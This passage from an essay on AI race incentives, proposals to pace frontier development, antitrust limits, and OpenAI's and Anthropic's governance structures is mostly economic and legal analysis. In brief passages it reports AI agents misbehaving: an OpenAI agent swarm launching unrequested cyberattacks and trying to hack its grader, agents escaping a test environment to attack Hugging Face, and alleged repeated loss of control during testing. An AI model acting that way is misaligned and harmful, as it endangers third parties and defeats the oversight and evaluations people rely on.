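The model assumes that the race has a finish line and that only the winner's safety precautions matter. Askell and colleagues point out that real developers may compete indefinitely to stay ahead. They would still have a reason to hurry, but could recover from losing a few months. Companies that enter a market later can also learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes, and some economists think this often outweighs the advantage of being first. If that is true in AI, developers have much less reason to skimp on safety.

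Armstrong and colleagues also assume that any added safety slows a team down. This is probably true of a six-month test, but not of work that makes a model both safer and more useful. And the teams they describe face no customers, courts or regulators before the race ends. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, yet they do not generally compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

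However, some of the assumptions are too optimistic. Teams in the model know exactly how risky their choices are, whereas a real developer may convince itself that a dangerous system is safe, so the percentages are no guide to the actual risk. The model is more useful for showing what raises or lowers that risk, and in particular why a developer with a comfortable lead can be more careful.

### When rivals can cooperate

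Developers could escape the race if each trusted the others to be careful. Askell and colleagues describe the choice with four payoffs. The table's numbers for these payoffs are invented.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 5 | 1 |

Cutting corners raises a company's payoff by 1 whether its rival is careful (5 instead of 4) or careless (1 instead of 0). The incentive therefore remains however much the companies trust each other, although both would be better off if both were careful (4 each) than if both cut corners (1 each).

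Suppose that lawsuits and lost customers reduce the reward for cutting corners against a careful rival from 5 to 3. Cutting corners is then worth 2p + 1, and a company does better by being careful if p is above one half. If a company that is careful alone also gets 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold falls to one third.

Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that favour cooperation. Companies are more likely to be careful if they trust each other, if they would gain a lot from everyone being careful, and if they would lose little by being careful alone. It also helps if a company would gain little by cheating while others are careful, and if the outcome would be very bad if everyone cheated. Cooperation is easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because a company that cheats today can expect retaliation later. Very rapid progress in AI would weaken that threat, since there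 might be no later chance to retaliate.

Self-regulation has had mixed success in other industries. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which experts generally rate above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent. One likely reason is that the nuclear regulator monitors the operators' programme and can impose penalties.

### What the computers cost

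AI developers have to order computing capacity years before they know what they will earn from it. The Next Web's October 2026 article *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* gives Bloomberg's total for commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

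Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. According to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as they deliver it.

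Anthropic has committed to paying billions for compute, but many of its business customers can leave with little or no notice. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign longer contracts.

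A pause is more threatening to a developer that can't cut its spending on computers when sales fall. In an invented example, a developer sells $100 million of AI services a month and spends $60 million on computers. It then delays a new model, and half its customers leave, which cuts sales to $50 million. If it could return half the computers, its spending would fall to $30 million and it would still earn $20 million a month. If it has to keep paying for all of them, it loses $10 million a month.

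Anthropic is in a similar position, but it has about $212 billion in cash, counting the proceeds of its listing and the $131 billion it held beforehand. That is enough to pay next year's computing bill three times over with no revenue. It could also keep selling its existing models if it paused research. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. During a pause, it could use the idle research computers for safety work or rent them to customers through its existing products.

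Anthropic could therefore afford a pause of a few months, but not several years of slow growth. The payments due next year are already slightly larger than its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, and its commitments from then to the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic tells investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it plans for growth near the bottom tenth of its range of forecasts, which leaves some slack it could use for caution.

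OpenAI has less room for restraint. The Next Web's November 2026 article *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. On that measure, OpenAI spent about $2 for every dollar of revenue. It would need its investors to keep funding it through a pause that made their shares less valuable.

### Restraint in 2026

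Anthropic nevertheless held back a valuable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research organisation tracking AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in its June 2026 article *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

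This fits the race model fairly well, because a developer with a lead can use some of it on safety and stay ahead. The restriction also lasted only two months. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay gave defenders time to fix flaws and probably cost Anthropic sales, but a serious cyberattack using its model would have cost it far more. The episode is good evidence that competition allows a delay of weeks or months, at least for a leader, but weaker evidence that Anthropic would give up its lead.

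In September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it wanted to put safety and alignment first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). The decision postpones a source of capital and also spares OpenAI some pressure from public shareholders at a time when it may need to make costly decisions. However, a company with growing losses also has ordinary business reasons to wait, and OpenAI continued to develop and release models.

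### The limits of acting alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic would now pause only if it was both leading the field and facing a material risk of catastrophe.

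The change is reasonable from a single company's point of view, since the race would continue if that company left. But if two developers are level, neither may consider itself the leader, and the race model implies that developers take the greatest risks in that situation.

Anthropic made a similar argument to the public and to investors. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June, days after filing confidentially to list its shares, the company suggested that a slowdown might benefit the world if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as making a slowdown depend on the whole industry.

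Releases did not slow down in the meantime. Google released four models in seven weeks, the last on November 18, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, a November 2026 report from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 only five months after Fable 5. Frequent releases can be safe if each is a small, well-tested step. But they show that restraint in 2026 was selective, because developers limited particular models while keeping up the general pace.

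### Asking for a way to slow down together

Many of the people building these systems want someone to change the incentives. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that 1,134 employees of frontier developers published an open letter on July 28. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later reached 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

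The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not call for an immediate one. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. A company is more likely to be careful if it knows that its rivals' staff share its worries. Schulman also wanted developers to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

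#### Amodei's plan

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, but he believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

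He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democracies coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian countries. The evaluators resemble the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would make cooperation easier by letting companies check whether rivals were keeping their promises. In the race model, however, knowing more about rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. Evaluators would therefore do best to report on each company's safety work and say little about how close it is to a breakthrough.

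Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to block risky training. The speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a rule could solve the problem in the race model because it binds everyone. If the law made both teams in the two-team example choose a safety level of at least 0.9, each could expect a payoff of 0.45 instead of 0.25.

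He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. It would delay AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve the democracies' lead. In the race model, a larger lead allows more caution, but export controls may also increase enmity. When everyone knows who is ahead, the leader's safety in the model equals its lead divided by enmity. If controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4.

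#### What Anthropic did by itself

Anthropic also slowed down more on its own than its prospectus had suggested it would. It promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not obviously punish the company for slowing down.

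The 14-day wait costs Anthropic little, since it can sell the model in the meantime. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. If rapid self-improvement took six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, as Häggström supposes, the 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total. The training delay is a larger concession, although a company can use six weeks to prepare a better training run.

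Amodei thinks Anthropic's "race to the top" works partly through hiring. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, caution can help a developer compete, contrary to the race model's assumption. He admits this works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect is real, but thinks it is not worthwhile if rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices and those practices remain far from adequate.

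#### OpenAI's capability limits

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's November 2026 article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

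Such an agreement needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely next words.

Kaplan replied on December 4 in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on it would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. Computing power also misses some of what makes models capable. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with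 fewer than 10^26 operations, and that better algorithms have driven most recent progress.

The exchange is encouraging because two close competitors discussed a limit in public and one of them shared data. But they had not agreed on what to measure, and a company will hesitate to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing down too.

### Whether the leaders are protecting themselves

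Critics suspect the companies want rules that keep out competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control, according to Axios' December 2026 article *AI leaders beg*. A company worth more than $1 trillion can pay for audits that a startup could not afford, and a speed limit might preserve the leader's position.

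Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom and wants regulation, but does not think the industry should police itself. He notes that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares. Others accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing how dangerous they are.

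Some details weaken the charge of capture. Amodei wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Both positions expose Anthropic to extra costs. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed Amodei's September call, though they too run large companies. A rule can benefit the leading developers and still make the public safer. The best protection against capture is for people outside the industry to write the details of the rules, exempt small developers who pose little risk and choose the evaluators.

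### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that agree to slow down may also break the law. Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from making agreements that harm customers, such as fixing prices, and an agreement to delay better products could look much the same. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press' September 2026 report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, the subscribers cite the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down as evidence of an illegal agreement. The suit could make executives more cautious about discussing specific limits, even though publicly supporting the same policy is different from agreeing to carry it out.

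Askell and colleagues argue that companies can cooperate on safety while continuing to compete on research. That works for sharing test methods or reporting accidents, but less well for agreements to limit the speed of research, because research is where the companies would still be competing. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work does not have to wait for a waiver.

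Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for its November 2026 publication *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance could specify which safety information companies may share, but it would protect them less than an exemption would, especially against private lawsuits like the subscribers'. If a law imposed the speed limit instead, the companies would not need an agreement.

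## Can company law hold a developer to its mission? The record of OpenAI

Until a law binds every developer, the people who control a company decide whether it holds back. OpenAI is the best test of whether a legal structure can keep control with people who put the mission first. It has had three structures in ten years, and people have fought over them in the boardroom and in court.

### From charity to capped profit

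OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, so the state's attorney general acts for the people the nonprofit is meant to benefit. Those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The founders expected donations to pay for the research, but by 2018 the board had concluded that they would fall far short. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, illustrates the costs with GPT-3, which was released in 2020 and took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

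In 2019, the nonprofit therefore set up a company that could raise money from investors and offer staff a share of the profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, which adopted the same mission and warned investors that the mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

The company also capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote at the time that if the company succeeded, it would create far more value than any before it, "in which case all but a fraction is returned to the world" (quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*). The arrangement worked like a Windfall Clause with a rate of zero up to the cap and 100 per cent above it.

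### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed both him and Brockman as directors. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Investors had no vote on who sat on the board, so the decision was formally final, but five days later Altman was set to return.

OpenAI's staff did the most to force Sam Altman's return. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. Other investors considered suing.

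The employees' motives are disputed. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. In 2025, a group of nonprofits told Bonta that staff had supported Altman to protect their money. OpenAI called that claim "outrageous" and described the employees as dedicated to the mission.

Whatever its motives, the board could have achieved little by standing firm. It would have kept control of a charity with hardly any researchers, while Microsoft, which had no duty to OpenAI's mission, employed the same people. Weiss warned that trustees' formal power counts for little when someone else supplies the money, computers and knowledge, and this case closely fits that warning. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that the dismissal may well have made OpenAI less safe.

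Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the staff letter, also left the board. Fortune (2024) described the three as focused on AGI safety. OpenAI then added five independent directors, a whistleblower hotline and a stricter policy on conflicts of interest.

The episode tested the board's power more than its judgement about safety. According to OpenAI's summary of an outside law firm's review, the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But directors trying to stop a dangerous model would have faced the same threat if most of the staff had disagreed with them.

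### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups, points out that the nonprofit would have had no more say over AI than any other shareholder with the same stake.

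OpenAI argued that it needed the change to raise money. Many potential investors had turned it down because it could not offer ordinary shares, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on a new structure. The economist Luigi Zingales, quoted in Obsolete, replied that limiting returns to 100 times the original investment hardly restricts fundraising. OpenAI's evidence shows that investors wanted the limits removed, but not that they would all have refused to invest if OpenAI had kept them.

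The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, were already reviewing the plan. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials, and OpenAI also mentions discussions with civic leaders.

Not For Private Gain still raised concerns about the revised plan, because the directors of a PBC would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, whereas the 2019 structure required directors to put the mission first.

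### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. Bonta's conditions are in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025), and Jennings obtained nearly the same terms. The table follows the clauses of the California memorandum.

| Clauses | What OpenAI agreed to | Limits |
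|---|---|---|
| 2 | The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them | The nonprofit's board may choose to give up the special shares that carry this power |
| 3–4 | The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit and publishes the OpenAI Charter | No clause forbids changes to the Charter |
| 7 | The nonprofit must approve a sale of the company, a change to its mission or new shares that can elect directors | Ordinary business decisions need no approval |
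| 8 | On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission | On everything else, they balance it against other interests |
| 9–11 | A committee of the nonprofit oversees safety and can halt a release | An unpublished document from 2024 defines part of its authority |
| 10, 14 | The committee's chair and, within a year, one more director sit only on the nonprofit's board | All the others may sit on both boards |
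| 17 | The PBC reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | No clause sets the measures of progress |
| 18–20 | Executives and directors meet the attorney general's office regularly, and it gets 21 days' notice of a change of control or mission | Notice is not a veto, though the attorney general can go to court |

Clause 8 departs furthest from ordinary PBC law. In the earlier example of a model released six months early, the directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the extra $2 billion against the risk of an accident, but OpenAI's directors may not consider the money. They could still argue that an early release serves humanity, since customers would also benefit. The clause therefore rules out the money as a reason for an early release but does not prohibit the release.

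The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all of the PBC's board meetings and sees the information its directors receive. Not For Private Gain calls the committee's approval rights the most important improvement on the 2024 plan. But it questions whether part-time directors without their own full-time staff and experts can check a company with thousands of employees.

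The PBC's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders, as well as the nonprofit, remove directors. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote, and those other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26 per cent of the shares after the restructuring. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, holders of about 90 per cent of the remaining shares would have to vote in favour. That would be hard to arrange, and the Foundation would appoint the replacement, but the threat of removal could still make a director more cautious about upsetting investors.

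One concession has already lost much of its value. A lawyer in Jennings' office called the Charter, which contained OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival, "one of the key concessions". Not For Private Gain also welcomed the concession, but warned that the promise would not legally bind the PBC unless the certificate of incorporation included it. OpenAI abandoned the promise less than six months later.

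### What the nonprofit gave up

The Foundation's largest loss was its right to all profits above the caps. In exchange, it received 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Before the restructuring, it had reportedly owned about 2 per cent, apart from its claim on those profits. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, worth $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

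Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors had put in $10 billion in total and could receive up to 100 times that, or $1 trillion. The table leaves out the nonprofit's old 2 per cent stake.

| Total value the company eventually creates | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
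| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30 trillion | $29 trillion | $7.8 trillion |

On these numbers, the nonprofit gains from the exchange if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $1.35 trillion. It loses most of what it was due if OpenAI dominates the world economy, which is the case the caps were meant for. Nobody outside the company can do the calculation with real figures, because OpenAI has not published the details of the caps.

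The Foundation will also receive more shares if OpenAI's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. According to a report that Obsolete cites, these shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a valuation of $5 trillion. That would not make up the $2.7 trillion difference in the example. Not For Private Gain adds that this reward gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed, even though its committee is supposed to decide when to slow down.

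Altman defended the change by saying that caps made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong companies. Yet if competition keeps OpenAI's profits moderate, the caps would never have cost investors anything. Investors who insisted on removing them presumably saw some chance of earning more than the caps allowed.

The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI. OpenAI had reserved AGI technology for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's rights, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI. Now the nonprofit can intervene only through its safety committee and its power over the PBC's board.

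### Whether the bargain was good enough

In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions to ensure that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" and that OpenAI would prioritize safety. Jennings said she had focused on keeping the mission ahead of profit, keeping the nonprofit in control and getting it a fair price. She had hired an investment bank to advise on the transaction.

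Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the new structure "impermissible" because it believed the nonprofit had been subordinated to the company. Not For Private Gain judged the structure contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but substantially better than the 2024 plan.

These judgements differ partly because they use different standards. The attorneys general won a great deal compared with the 2024 plan, but the nonprofit still lost control of everyday business and its claim to the largest profits, both of which it had under OpenAI's previous structure. Legal experts told Obsolete that the previous structure is the right standard, since a charity should make such a change only if it advances the mission. OpenAI replies that without more capital it would fall behind companies with no charitable purpose, but this familiar argument for being at the frontier could justify almost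 any concession to investors.

The critics' best evidence is the overlap between the two boards. In October 2025, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the PBC. In September 2026, the Foundation appointed a second independent director, Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. That made two independent directors out of 11, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year.

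The other nine directors would have to judge their own work. A director who approved a risky contract for the PBC would have to decide, for the Foundation, whether to dismiss themselves over it. The memorandum requires annual training on these conflicting duties. Todor Markov, a former employee, thinks the overlap matters less than it seems, because Foundation directors always owe a duty to the mission, which an attorney general can enforce.

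### A legal form designed for the opposite case

Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that the PBC form itself is the problem. Delaware designed it for for-profit businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, but OpenAI started with a public purpose and added profit. Goldblatt thinks this reversal makes three parts of the law work badly.

The protection for directors matters most. A company could, for example, earn $50 million a year by charging schools in poor countries for its AI. If it started as an ordinary business, PBC law protects directors who give the schools free access, although shareholders lose money. But people would expect free access from a company that started as a charity, and there the same law protects directors who decide to charge.

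The second is a rule, section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's company law, that lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for careless decisions. Goldblatt argues that this shields the decisions a mission-controlled company most needs to police. The third is that courts have no clear benchmark for whether directors struck a reasonable balance, since profit is now a legitimate aim and "the benefit of humanity" is very broad.

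The Court of Chancery's first PBC ruling, in July 2026, supports Goldblatt because it gave directors wide protection for informed and disinterested choices. Clause 8 partly answers Goldblatt by removing the balancing on safety and security, but it would not help the schools and does not clearly cover lobbying or advertising. The rule on damages does not excuse disloyalty or bad faith, and a court can still order a company to change course.

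Goldblatt also objects that the safeguards apply to the wrong events. The Foundation must approve a sale or a change of mission, but steady commercial pressure may never produce a decision that needs its approval. When OpenAI relaxed its limits on advertising in April 2026, for example, no clause in the memorandum required it to ask the Foundation first.

These structures also leave a gap when a government applies pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic resisted demands from the Department of Defense at great commercial risk. OpenAI, which had the more elaborate structure, did not visibly resist. Goldblatt concludes that the leaders' conviction made the difference. That is plausible, but two companies' behaviour in one dispute is limited evidence. Goldblatt still sees some value in such structures because they make failures more visible and costly, and give outsiders a chance to respond.

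### Musk v. Altman

A trial in 2026 might have settled whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given the nonprofit $38 million, sued in August 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping them. He sought Altman's removal from the board and damages for OpenAI's charitable arm. An expert witness for Musk attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

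OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It said Musk had wanted control for himself and was now trying to damage a competitor to his own company, xAI.

The court never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, as Musk alleged. After three weeks of evidence in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day, May 18, 2026, and dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding (The Decoder, 2026).

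The trust claim had a three-year time limit. OpenAI argued that the time had run out long before, since Musk stopped donating directly in 2017 and OpenAI set up its company in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was complete, or at least that he learned of it, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. Even if he won it, a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust.

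The verdict shows why donors are poorly placed to enforce a charity's mission, though it did not decide whether the restructuring was lawful. When a charity changes gradually, a donor who sues early can show little harm, and one who waits may miss the deadline. California's attorney general has more time, with ten years to bring such a case.

### The three dismissals of October 2026

A safety committee also depends on staff who will tell it when something is wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

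The researchers gave their account in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny dealing with outsiders in ways their jobs did not allow.

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was investigating a security incident at the company. He said he was told that the reason for his dismissal was the way he had communicated with METR.
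- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter explains that she asked the IT department to remove it, that it failed to do so, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

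Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, and its staff may break a reasonable rule with good intentions. But Korbak and colleagues say that the METR investigation was already under way while OpenAI was still writing its policies for it. If so, other employees would have reason to avoid outside evaluators, even if OpenAI did not intend that.

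The memorandum gives little help in such a dispute, because none of its clauses protects an employee who raises a safety concern or gives the committee a say in dismissals. Three researchers who disagree with management have no power comparable to that of nearly the whole staff in 2023, who could reverse a board's decision by threatening to leave.

### What the structure has stopped

OpenAI's origin as a charity did stop the 2024 plan. The attorneys general could block or reshape it only because a nonprofit owned the company, which gave them charitable assets to protect. The nonprofit's board had itself approved the idea, so it took officials outside the company to enforce the law.

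The structure did not prevent a serious safety failure nine months after the restructuring. In July 2026, in the incident that METR investigated, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The committee could not have prevented this by halting a release, because OpenAI had not released the models. But the committee also oversees development, so it could have demanded stricter controls on testing.

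Bonta sued the Foundation and the PBC on November 16 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, neither the duty to consider only the mission nor the promise to keep the attorney general informed worked as intended.

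The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. These laws also apply to companies with no mission, so Bonta did not need the memorandum to sue.

It is harder to know whether the committee has ever stopped or delayed a model. The memorandum does not require the committee to publish its decisions, and executives may have dropped risky plans because they expected it to object. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to make the committee record its reasons for each important decision at the time. These records would let them check whether the committee had considered only the mission, even when it allowed a release.

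## Can trustees outweigh investors, founders and staff? The case of Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) works less directly than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, who oversee the managers. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic listed its shares and raised $81.3 billion, which gave those directors many new shareholders to satisfy. That day, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*, asked who gets to say no when the company's commercial interests conflict with its mission. The answer depends on the dispute, because Anthropic has divided power among its trustees, founders, staff and investors.

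### The design of 2023

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and spent two years revising it with outside lawyers. The trust it announced in 2023 has five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though Anthropic's board chose the first five.

The trust owns a special class of stock, Class T, which it uses to elect and remove directors. Its power was to grow in stages until it could elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic chose this gradual approach because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure and thought that a young company often works best with few people to consult.

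The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public's interests, but normally only shareholders can vote them out. Anthropic argues that letting the trustees vote them out too should give directors a reason to take the mission seriously.

However, the trustees' instructions are fairly mild. They must ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances" its shareholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. By contrast, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. An Anthropic trustee could therefore support a somewhat risky release in good faith because the commercial benefit was large.

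### Five classes of stock

In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic divides its stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
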